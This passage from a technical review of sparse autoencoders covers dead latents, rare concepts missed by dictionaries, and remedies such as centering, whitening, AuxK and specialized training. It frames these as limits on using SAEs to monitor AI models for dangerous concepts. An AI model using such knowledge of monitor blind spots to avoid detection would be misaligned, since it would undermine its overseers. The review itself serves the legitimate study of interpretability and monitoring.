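The direct remedy, mean-centering, sets $\mathbf{b}$ to the mean before training starts. This cut the initial share of dead latents from 83 per cent to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent on AlphaFold3. Since mean-centering does not change the selection rule, these results are strong evidence that the large mean caused the dead latents.

Simon and colleagues also tested whether the extra latents were useful by counting how many of 187 biological concepts from the protein database SwissProt were detected by at least one ESM3 latent with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect.

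| Latents in the dictionary | Concepts found without centering | Concepts found with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centered dictionary of 2,048 latents thus found more concepts than an uncentered one four times its size. For a monitor, this is better evidence than a count of live latents. But the researchers picked the 187 concepts from a list of 833 because latents in a related model had already detected them moderately well, so the hardest concepts were probably left out. Even so, the largest centered dictionary missed 60 of the 187.

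Another result from ESM3 shows that the count of dead latents can be a misleading guide to how many concepts a dictionary finds. Normalizing each activation and rescaling it to a fixed length reduced the share of dead latents from about 75 to about 20 per cent, but the resulting dictionary found fewer concepts than one trained without preprocessing.

### When a few directions hold most of the variation

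In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, mean-centering lowered the initial death rate from 96 to 73 per cent, but about 58 per cent of latents were still dead after training. Four of the 4,096 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, account for 99 per cent of the variance in Evo1's activations. A latent's score therefore hardly varies unless its encoder row aligns with one of those four, and the best-aligned latents outscore the others on almost every token.

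Whitening removes the imbalance in variance between directions by subtracting the mean, rotating the activations onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation. If two components have variances of 100 and 1, the centered activation (10, 1) becomes (1, 1). Whitening reduced Evo1's initial death rate to zero. Simon and colleagues recommend it when the activations' effective rank is below about 2 per cent of the number of dimensions. Effective rank is a count of directions that gives little weight to those with little variance.

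The drawback of whitening is that the SAE may treat weak directions as equal to strong ones, even if they contain only noise. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) tested whitening on two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers that could read only one latent became about 7 per cent more accurate in relative terms, while the variance explained by the SAE fell by about 5 per cent. This could be a good trade-off for a monitor. However, the accuracy figure is an average over 35 classification tasks and does not show whether accuracy improved for rare concepts.

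Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found a milder form of the same imbalance in language models. The outputs of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, had an effective rank of about 60 per cent of their dimensions. The effective rank was about 90 per cent for the outputs of feed-forward networks and for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. SAEs trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead latents.

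Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes the starting weights, not the data. It draws random decoder directions, projects them onto the strongest principal components (768 of 4,096 in most of their experiments) and copies the result into the encoder rows. On attention outputs from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents, this cut dead latents from about 16,000 to 4, whereas AuxK left 55. Projecting onto random directions instead made training worse, so the benefit comes from matching the subspace to the data.

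With a million latents, the method still left many dead. Wang and colleagues cut the share of dead latents from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent only by also using SparseAdam, an optimizer that updates a latent's weights and momentum only when the latent has a gradient. With ordinary momentum, a latent that fires after a long idle period can get such a large update that it stops firing again. The method also does not suit Evo1, where one of the strongest 768 components still dominates the rest.

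Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between effective rank and dead latents but say its cause is unresolved. Their results show that effective rank cannot be the only factor. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents, with 32 active per token, on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. Layers 15 and 23 had almost the same effective rank (3,611 and 3,634), but 61 per cent of latents were dead at layer 15 and about 1 per cent at layer 23.

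### Massive activations

A large mean is easy to confuse with the outliers described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which found that a very few values in a language model can be 100,000 times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B these values appear in two fixed coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. By contrast, the large values behind Simon's $\gamma$ recur on every token. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) describes another persistent kind of outlier, last-layer coordinates that are extreme on most inputs and help the model predict frequent words.

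Subtracting the mean does not remove massive activations. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 on 1 per cent of tokens and zero on the rest. Its mean is 10, so centering changes the two values to 990 and −10. If the other 767 coordinates each have a variance of 1, this one still accounts for 93 per cent of the total variance. Centering also introduces an offset of −10 on every ordinary token.

In real models, such an offset can kill latents. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55 per cent of latents were dead at the start without centring and 89 per cent with it. Simon and colleagues therefore centre on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, because a few extreme tokens hardly move it. This reduced the share of dead latents to zero.

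Massive activations also distort what live latents do. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models, even after they subtracted the mean. Top-k SAEs reconstructed that direction from different latents in each training run. On GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. An operator who used this measure to pick latents to monitor would mostly get ones that help reconstruct that direction.

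The same direction inflates reconstruction scores. SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan recommend removing that direction before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error in the remaining directions by about a third. Whitening reduced that error by a similar amount but more than doubled the total error.

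### Language models and death during training

The argument that latents are dead from the start is weakest for language models, the kind of model that safety researchers most want to monitor. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model in their main comparison. In some layers, many latents were dead at the start, including about a third in one layer of GPT-2 and two-thirds in one layer of ModernBERT, but centering reduced both figures to zero.

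These were small models, with fewer than half a billion parameters, and the dictionaries had 8,192 latents. The 61 per cent death rate in Llama-3.1-8B shows that the problem also occurs in larger language models. That rate fell to 0.4 per cent when Wang and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 per token.

Latents that are alive at the start can also die during training. Simon and colleagues trained a centered ReLU SAE on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. The mean caused no dead latents at the start, but with the strongest sparsity penalty about 80 per cent died during training. High learning rates had a similar effect. *Aligned Training* (2026) addresses such deaths by constraining the SAE's weights throughout training. On Pythia and Gemma, this reduced dead latents to nearly zero, from about 20 per cent in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, without resampling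 or auxiliary losses. This suggests that the starting geometry accounts for only some of the deaths in language models.

### What remains of the one-failure view

A dead latent gets no gradient because it is not selected, and the geometry of the activations determines which latents start out dead. In the earlier three-latent example, latent 1 was selected because its encoder row was longer by chance. When the activations have a large mean, even latents with encoder rows of equal length have very different pre-activations before training, so a large mean is a strong cause of dead latents in a way that a chance disadvantage is not. In the frozen-offset experiment, latents that top-k had left dead became active again once competing latents weakened, which shows that a missing gradient need not be permanent.

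Routers can start with a similar problem. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports that a mean shared by all router inputs biases every token toward the same experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that a load-balancing loss counters this by making the router insensitive to shared directions.

A latent that is dead from the start has not learned any concept, so its death reduces the dictionary's capacity without removing a particular concept. Restoring that capacity does not guarantee that it will be used for rare concepts. Wang and colleagues looked at the weakest directions in their attention outputs, with and without Active Subspace Initialization. The method more than doubled the number of live latents, but only eight of them had a cosine similarity above 0.1 with those directions, compared with six without it. The reconstruction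 error in those directions barely changed. They may contain no separate concepts, or their signal may be too small for an SAE to learn. If a dangerous concept were represented there, neither dictionary would be likely to have a latent for it.

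## The view that rare concepts are missed because they are rare

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, even when none are dead, and a large model seems to represent many more concepts than that. According to the third view, the SAE uses its latents for the concepts that reduce the training loss most, which are mostly common ones, and leaves out the rest. Reviving dead latents would then help only by giving the SAE more latents to use, as a larger dictionary would.

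### The missing London boroughs

The main evidence comes from the part of the Claude 3 Sonnet study where Templeton and colleagues looked for latents that matched particular concepts. They gave the model a short text ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each latent responded to. A human rater then judged whether each explanation named the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the latent responded to. For Feynman, "mid-20th-century physicists" would not have counted, but "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" barely would have.

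Claude 3 Sonnet knew about London boroughs for which the researchers' largest dictionary had no obvious latent. The model could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in that dictionary, where about 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. The true share of boroughs with latents may be somewhat higher, because the test overlooks any latent that ranked sixth or lower.

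To see which concepts were missing, the researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Elements with many mentions almost always had a latent, while those with few or none did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents. After the researchers rescaled frequency by that number, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent were nearly the same for all three dictionaries.

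The table applies this rule to two concepts, one occurring once in a million tokens and the other once in a billion. It compares each concept's frequency with a threshold of exactly one over the number of live latents. The last row is hypothetical.

| Latents in the dictionary | Live latents | One-in-a-million concept | One-in-a-billion concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.03 million | at the threshold | 970 times too rare |
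| 4.2 million | 2.7 million | 2.7 times the threshold | 370 times too rare |
| 34 million | 12 million | 12 times the threshold | 83 times too rare |
| 34 million | 34 million | 34 times the threshold | 30 times too rare |

Reviving all 22 million dead latents would help with concepts that occur between once in 12 million and once in 34 million tokens. It would make little difference to the one-in-a-billion concept, for which Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents. If 35 per cent of latents were live, as in their largest dictionary, it would need nearly 3 billion in total. It would also need more training text. If an SAE needed 1,000 occurrences of a concept to learn it, this one would require a trillion tokens. Even then, a perfect latent for the concept would have a 99 per cent chance of counting as dead over the usual 10 million tokens,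 and a method that resets dead latents could overwrite it.

The rule is based on concepts with unambiguous one-word names, but many concepts that matter for safety, such as an intention to deceive, have no such name. It is also a correlation, and text that is rare in the SAE's training data was also rare in Claude's, so Claude itself may represent rare concepts only weakly. Templeton and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the SAE misses these concepts for that reason or because it saw too few examples.

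### Why the loss favours common concepts

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing up latents. Concept *i* occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and gets $n_i$ latents, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains each time it occurs. The SAE then minimizes

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

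where *N* is the size of the dictionary. For the losses to add up like this, each latent must serve only one concept and different concepts must lie at right angles, which is not true under superposition. The model is therefore a simplification.

In the simplest case, each concept is a single direction that is either present with strength 1 or absent. A concept without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs, while a concept with a latent adds only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. If concept $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, its latent therefore reduces the average loss per token by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the reduction is 0.0000009 for a one-in-a-million concept and a thousandth of that for a one-in-a-billion concept. The best dictionary of *N* latents gives one to each of the *N* most common concepts, and larger dictionaries add concepts in order of frequency.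 This fits the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strength also matters, because a concept twice as strong leaves four times the squared error when the SAE misses it. A latent for a concept that is both rare and weak therefore reduces the loss least, even though a monitor's operator may care most about such a concept.

Concepts with more than one dimension could make the problem worse. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle. With each extra latent, the SAE could divide the circle into smaller arcs and reconstruct them slightly better, and the loss kept falling until the SAE had used dozens of latents on the circle. If such a concept occurs on one token in 100, and another latent would cut its loss by only 0.001 per occurrence, that latent reduces the average loss by 0.00001 per token. This is 11 times the reduction from a first latent for the one-in-a-million concept.

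To see how far this could go, they assumed that frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that every concept's loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows only as

$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large would find only 5.4 times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept could absorb extra latents in this way, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million concepts, even though every latent was in use.

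Michaud and colleagues cannot tell whether real dictionaries behave like this, because they do not know the concepts' true frequencies or shapes. When they let the points in their toy data vary in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped subdividing early, so the problem may be small in practice. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries are an ambiguous example. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to eleven in the largest, which still lacks latents for many London boroughs. Those eleven could represent slices of one concept or narrower concepts that are useful in themselves.

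### Rare concepts are slow to learn

A rare concept may not be learned even if a latent is free to represent it. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, show that the average gradient of a latent's decoder direction is proportional to how often the concept occurs. If two latents point equally far from their concepts and one concept is a thousand times rarer, its latent improves a thousand times more slowly. With 16,384 concepts on a Zipf curve, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least 16,384 times as long as the fastest to remove the same share of its error. For Adam, which many SAEs are trained with, their simplified analysis still gives a factor of at least 128.

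Their remedy is to divide each update by the concept's estimated frequency, so that rare and common directions are learned at the same rate. No one has to name a concept in advance. They built this remedy into an SAE called BeFOND, which also replaces the encoder with repeated rounds of inference in which latents compete to explain the input.

In tests on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built from synthetic activations with known concepts, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of the concepts better than the standard SAEs did. But every dictionary in these tests had 16,384 latents for 16,384 concepts, enough for each concept to have its own. Real dictionaries probably have fewer latents than there are concepts. In that case, faster learning does not change which concepts reduce the loss most. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses dictionaries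 of only 4,096 latents on the same benchmark, and assumes that they learn roughly the first 4,096 concepts and leave out the other 12,288.

Vafaii and colleagues measured how accurately a classifier could detect a concept from a single latent on the language model Gemma-2-2B. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, BeFOND's accuracy rose from 77.1 to 78.9 per cent, while two standard designs gained about 0.6 percentage points. BeFOND made better use of the extra latents, but its gain is an average over 113 tasks and does not show whether detection of rare concepts improved.

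### A concept spread over several latents

A combination of other latents may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The 40 per cent of boroughs without a latent may therefore still appear in the SAE's reconstruction.

Image models offer some evidence that sets of latents match concepts better than single ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) start with the latent that best matches a human label, then add latents that cover the remaining cases until the F1 score stops improving. These sets consistently matched the labels better than the best single latent. But the method counts a concept as present if any latent in the set fires,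 which suits a concept whose cases are divided among several latents. For New York City, the latent for large non-capital cities and the latent for the state must both fire, because either alone would also flag other large non-capital cities or everything else in the state.

Concepts represented by combinations of latents are hard to monitor, partly because of false alarms. Suppose a dangerous concept occurs once in a billion tokens and shows up only as two latents firing together, each of which fires on one token in 1,000. An alarm based on just one of the latents would produce about a million false alarms for every real case. Requiring both to fire would still produce about a thousand, if the two fire independently on ordinary text.

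The other difficulty is that finding the combination takes labelled examples of the concept. An operator who has such examples could also train a probe on the activations. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of the Earth-observation model AlphaEarth, counted how many of 159 classes at least one unit could pick out, even weakly. Single coordinates of the original activations covered 151 classes, while the latents of various SAEs covered between 111 and 146. An operator who has no examples and relies on the dictionary to find unfamiliar dangers would see only familiar latents firing and have no reason to combine them.

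### Tests by frequency in language models

Several tests from 2026 bear on how frequency affects coverage in language models, but none repeats Templeton's measurement. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested whether a latent that fires on a text still fires when the text is paraphrased. They trained top-k SAEs on GPT-2 and grouped the latents by frequency. As they increased both the dictionary size and the number of active latents, the share of rare latents' firings that survived a paraphrase fell from 65.0 to 58.5 per cent. For common latents, it fell from 99.8 to 95.6 per cent.

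When they varied the two settings separately, raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the figure for rare latents from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent, while changing the dictionary size made almost no difference. Rare latents often score only just high enough to enter the top *k*, so a small change in wording can push them out. Part of the decline may occur because a larger *k* admits weaker firings, which are easier to lose. Some rare latents may also represent the wording itself, in which case they should stop firing when it changes.

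This result complicates one remedy for dead latents. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated them in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B by making the same change, from 32 to 128 active latents per token. If the GPT-2 result generalises, a dictionary can gain live latents while its rare ones become less reliable. Huang and colleagues recovered about 9 percentage points by training the SAE on pairs of paraphrases, so that latents active on the original text kept their rank on the paraphrase. This method needs no list of concepts, but their "rare" latents fire on 0.5 to 5 per cent of activations, thousands of times as often as a one-in-a-million concept. Huang and colleagues left rarer latents out of the averages because they had too little data on them.

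*C²R* (2026) found no such disadvantage for rarer concepts. It measured absorption in Gemma-2-2B latents for the 26 letters of the alphabet. Absorption occurs when a more specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases, as when a latent for "short" fires in place of the latent for words beginning with S. Latents for Q, J and X had absorption rates below 10 per cent, no worse than those for common letters. However, even the rarest letter is common by the standards of the Claude 3 Sonnet study.

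Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, yet only 2 per cent of its latents closely matched latents in the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Reconstruction therefore becomes good long before the set of latents stabilises. They also tried choosing training activations that were far apart from one another, which might be expected to favour unusual concepts without anyone having to name them. Latents became easier to explain in most comparisons, but reconstruction got worse, and detecting concepts from a single latent did not consistently improve.

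### Training on text where the concept is common

If an SAE misses a concept because the concept is rare in the training text, one remedy is to change the text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small set of seed examples from the subject of interest. They use a retrieval model to turn the seeds and a large collection of documents into vectors, and pick the documents closest to the seeds. They then continue training an existing SAE on these documents and call the result a Specialized SAE.

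For physics, they expanded 9,200 seed tokens into 13.9 million tokens of web text and trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the language model Gemma-2B for another 1,000 steps. To see why this could work, suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text but once in 10,000 tokens of retrieved text. A random sample of 13.9 million tokens would probably not contain the concept, while the retrieved sample would contain it about 1,390 times. If Templeton's rule carried over, an SAE with 16,384 live latents would be more likely than not to learn it from the retrieved text.

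The Specialized SAE preserved the model's predictions on physics text better than an SAE trained further on general text, and it represented more of the rare physics words. The researchers counted a rare word as represented if it was among the ten words that any one latent most strongly pushes the model to predict. This measure is indirect, because a latent can promote a word without firing reliably when the related concept is present. Even so, the experiment helps answer the question that the Claude 3 Sonnet study left open. The language model stayed the same and only the SAE's training text changed, so rarity in that text must account for at least some of the missing concepts.

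Their most practical test used a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers removed latents related to gender and measured accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst. Accuracy on that group was 76.0 per cent with a general SAE and 88.5 per cent with a Specialized SAE built from five example biographies. After they retrained the classifier, the figures were 89.0 and 89.5 per cent. Gender and nursing are not rare concepts either, so this test shows the benefit of relevant data more than the recovery of rare concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting differences in data and supervision when comparing general and specialized dictionaries, because better coverage of the subject can be mistaken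 for a better architecture.

Retrieval requires someone who knows the subject and can supply examples of it, though not a list of every concept. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that unrepresentative seed examples can leave out relevant concepts. An operator worried about bioweapons could build a Specialized SAE for biology, but not one for a danger that nobody had thought of.

### Giving more weight to large errors

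Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective in a way that needs no seeds. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, in which a rare failure hardly counts. Tilted risk instead combines the losses $L_1,\dots,L_B$ of the tokens in a batch as

$$\tilde{L}(t)=\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{tL_i}\right)$$

This approaches the average loss as *t* nears zero and the largest loss in the batch as *t* grows. Each token's influence on training is proportional to $e^{tL_i}$. Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 1. The unusual token has 1 per cent of the weight in ordinary training and 48 per cent with *t* = 5.

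In a small test on a model trained to write children's stories, with a dictionary of 64 latents, tilted risk reduced the error on rare words but slightly raised the average error. On the physics SAE, it increased the share of rare words among those the latents represented. The latents also fired more broadly. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as trading precision for recall, which for a monitor would mean fewer missed cases and more false alarms.

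Tilted risk can in principle help with concepts that nobody has named, but it gives more weight to tokens with large errors, which need not contain rare concepts. The first token of a text has massive activations and could dominate training unless the researchers removed it or rescaled the activations. Tilted risk would barely help with a rare concept that adds little to the activation. In the example from the first section, the missing concept left a squared error of only 0.09, so tilted risk would give that token less weight than any token the SAE reconstructed worse.

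### Rarely used experts

Experts also learn more slowly when they are rarely used. He, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* that an expert's average gradient over all tokens equals its average over the tokens it receives, multiplied by the share it receives. Over 100,000 training steps, an expert that the router selects 1 per cent of the time is updated only 1,000 times on average.

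Rarely used experts can still matter. When He and colleagues removed the least-used quarter of the experts from two MoE models, performance fell by more than 10 per cent. This shows that the removed experts were important together, but not that each held knowledge of a rare subject.

Their remedy applies to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task. It keeps two experts active on every token, with weights that the router still adjusts, and steers experts that are less useful for the task towards inactivity. The always-active experts get a gradient from every token and can take over some of what the others had learned. For the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3, the average score on four difficult science and mathematics tests was 70.2 per cent with this method, compared with 66.3 for ordinary fine-tuning and 67.3 for the best competing method. The developer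 doesn't have to name any rare concepts but must choose the task, and knowledge unrelated to it may be lost.

Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, bring the idea behind tilted risk to MoE models. They treat each expert as a group and give more weight to the experts with the highest losses. The loss that their method assigns to expert *i* is

$$\ell_i=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{x:\,i\in T(x)}c_i(x)\,\ell(x)$$

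Here *B* is the number of tokens in the batch, $\ell(x)$ is the model's loss on token *x*, and $c_i(x)$ is the expert's routing weight multiplied by the size of its output. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, the method raised the average score on seven tests from 66.3 to 67.7 per cent. In a smaller model, it reduced the spread of losses between experts by about 8 per cent and made the model slightly more robust to poor routing. When the researchers replaced each token's best experts with middle-ranked ones, the loss rose from 3.18 to 7.07, compared with 3.19 to 7.25 under standard training.

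This method needs no named concept either, but its formula may not favour rare subjects because it divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, not the number the expert received. If the factors $c_i$ are equal, an expert with 1 per cent of the tokens and an average loss of 5 scores 0.05, while one with 20 per cent of the tokens and an average loss of 2.5 scores 0.5. The second expert gets more weight despite its lower average loss. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method on data with rare subjects.

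Neither MoE remedy would give a monitor a detector for a rare concept. An expert that runs on every token can still store rare knowledge and use it when it is relevant, but if a latent fires on every token, its firing doesn't indicate whether the concept is present.

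## Does reviving dead latents make them useful?

Mean-centering stops many latents from being dead at the start of training. Older remedies instead give dead latents a new signal during training. Simon and colleagues describe the idea as treating dead latents as stuck and pushing them. These methods often leave almost no dead latents, but it is much less clear that the revived latents represent anything worth monitoring, and the methods may even do harm for very rare concepts.

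### Resampling and ghost gradients

Researchers at Anthropic introduced resampling in 2023. At intervals during training, they reset the weights of latents that had stopped firing to point towards inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly.

The earlier three-latent example shows why this can work. At best, latent 1 points midway between the inputs A = (0.8, 0.6) and B = (0.6, 0.8), which leaves a squared error of 0.02 on each. Suppose latent 1's encoder row and decoder direction both have length 1, and resampling resets the idle latent 2 to (0.8, 0.6). Latent 2 then scores 1 on A, compared with 0.99 for latent 1, and reconstructs A exactly. Latent 1 still scores higher on B, 0.99 to 0.96, so it now trains on B alone and moves towards B until that error disappears too.

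Gao and colleagues resampled their ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 four times during training, and these ended up with a similar number of dead latents to their top-k SAEs, or fewer. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a simpler version, which resets dead latents to random directions every 15,000 steps. The new directions are not chosen to capture what the SAE has missed.

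Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed ghost gradients in 2024 as an improvement on resampling. Their method computes a second reconstruction from the dead latents alone and passes gradients back through it, without resetting any weights. This lets dead latents learn even though they add nothing to the SAE's actual output.

### AuxK and tied initialization

AuxK, which Gao and colleagues describe as similar to ghost gradients, trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ that the live latents leave:

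$$L_{\text{aux}}=\lVert\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert^2,\qquad \hat{\mathbf{e}}=\sum_{j\in D} z_j\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

Here *D* contains the dead latents with the highest scores on that token, typically 512 of them. Training then minimizes $L+\alpha L_{\text{aux}}$, with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. The extra term adds only about 10 per cent more computation, because the SAE has already computed the scores.

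AuxK gives a dead latent a different target from resampling. In the three-latent example, latent 1's output on A leaves the error (0.1, −0.1). AuxK pulls a dead latent's decoder direction towards that error rather than towards A. If both latents could fire, they would reconstruct A exactly. With *k* = 1, the revived latent could fire only in place of latent 1, which would make the reconstruction worse. Real SAEs let dozens of latents fire together, so such corrections can be useful, but they may not match a concept a person could name.

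Gao and colleagues also tie the initial weights, so that each encoder row starts parallel to its own decoder direction but can diverge from it during training. The gradients suggest why this reduces the number of dead latents. If a latent's two vectors point in unrelated directions, it fires on inputs that contain almost none of the direction it adds. Its output then increases the error, and training lowers its score on those inputs until it stops firing. When the vectors are parallel, the latent adds a direction that the input contains. Tied initialization also improved reconstruction substantially.

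The figures of 90 per cent dead latents without countermeasures and 7 per cent with them come from different dictionaries, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the countermeasures. The first is the worst case in tests on GPT-2 with 2 million latents, and the second is for the 16-million-latent dictionary trained on GPT-4. They do show that deaths can be very common and that a huge dictionary can largely avoid them. In the GPT-2 tests, Gao and colleagues credit most of the improvement to AuxK and tied initialization together. With either method or both, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell.

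Gao and colleagues initialize the SAE's offset to the geometric median of a sample of activations, which should remove most of any large mean. Up to 90 per cent of latents died anyway, so a large mean was probably not the main cause of these deaths. When a large mean keeps latents' scores below zero, AuxK cannot revive them, and centering has to come first.

### Latents that are underused but not dead

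AuxK stops training a latent on the leftover error once the latent fires again. Ayonrinde suspects that many revived latents remain underused and proposes a broader loss, aux_zipf, which applies AuxK's formula to "dying" latents. A latent is dying if it is in the least-used quarter of the dictionary and fires less than 60 per cent as often as a fitted Zipf curve predicts for its rank. The loss is meant to keep weak latents from dying and to help recently revived ones recover. SAEs trained with it had fewer dead latents than SAEs trained without it, but Ayonrinde did not test separately what the rescued latents represented.

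The threshold could wrongly class latents for rare concepts as dying. If a dictionary has 131,072 latents, with 32 active on each token, and their use follows Ayonrinde's curve for GPT-2 (frequency proportional to 1/(rank + 6.8)), the least-used latent should fire on about one token in 40,000. A latent that fires on fewer than one in 67,000 would then count as dying. A perfect detector of a one-in-a-million concept would almost never count as dead over 10 million tokens, but by this untested estimate it would always count as dying, and aux_zipf would keep training it on errors unrelated to its concept.

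### Fewer dead latents, mixed results

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, provide one of the few tests of AuxK on a practical task. They trained SAEs to help a search system match medical questions with relevant documents. In this test, each SAE had 9,216 latents and was trained on embeddings from Google's Gemini, which represent each text as a single list of numbers. They counted a latent as dead if it fired on none of the training documents or questions. The table gives averages over three training runs.

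| Active latents per text | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK | Unfamiliar collections where search got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 (29%) | 38 (0.4%) | 1 of 5 |
| 128 | 1,296 (14%) | 184 (2%) | 2 of 5 |

Search quality did not clearly improve in any comparison. It stayed about the same on the collection used for training and on most of the others. The largest drop was from 39.6 to 33.1 on a set of medical science questions, measured on a 100-point scale that rewards placing relevant documents near the top. The other two drops were about 2 points each.

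One possible reason is that reviving latents has the same effect as enlarging the dictionary, which also hurt search on unfamiliar texts. With a different embedding model and 128 active latents, increasing the dictionary from 3,072 to 21,504 latents lowered the score on one unfamiliar collection from 71.8 to 64.5. The additional latents may have fitted the training texts too closely. The result may not carry over to SAEs that monitor language models, because the SAEs tested here took one embedding per text as input, and part of their training loss rewarded good search results.

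In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on GPT-2, with and without a loss that they call ghost grads but that has the same formula as AuxK. The loss stopped the number of dead latents from growing, and it improved accuracy, precision and recall on a test of whether the SAEs distinguish word meanings. The test used pairs of sentences that shared a word, such as "space" in "outer space" and in "the space between his teeth". The latent that fired most strongly on the word should be the same in both sentences if the meaning is the same, and different if it is not.

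This is evidence that keeping latents from dying can help a dictionary distinguish meanings, at least those of ordinary words. But the gain may come from the other latents rather than the revived ones, because with more latents in use, the others may have had fewer meanings to cover.

SynthSAEBench has 16,384 known concepts, about 34 of which are present in a typical sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on it. They applied AuxK to BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents per sample but let the number vary between samples. When that average was only 15, the number of latents that did not fire in a million test samples rose despite AuxK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these latents still fired occasionally, but at intervals much longer than the window used to count a latent as dead. They suggest that training had settled into a poor solution.

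A latent that almost never fires misses nearly every instance of every concept in this benchmark, because even the rarest concept occurs about once in 2,000 samples. AuxK therefore kept these latents from dying completely but did not make them useful. In a language model, a latent that fires this rarely might still be a good detector of something very rare.

The problem was worse in Matryoshka SAEs, in which the groups made up of the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must each reconstruct the activation on their own. Standard AuxK trains a dead latent among the first 128 on the small error left by all 4,096 latents, but that latent also needs to help reduce the much larger error left by the first 128. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each group its own auxiliary loss, based on that group's error. This left fewer dead latents, though not zero, and produced better SAEs, especially when few latents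 could fire. So the error that dead latents learn from matters, as well as whether they get a gradient at all.

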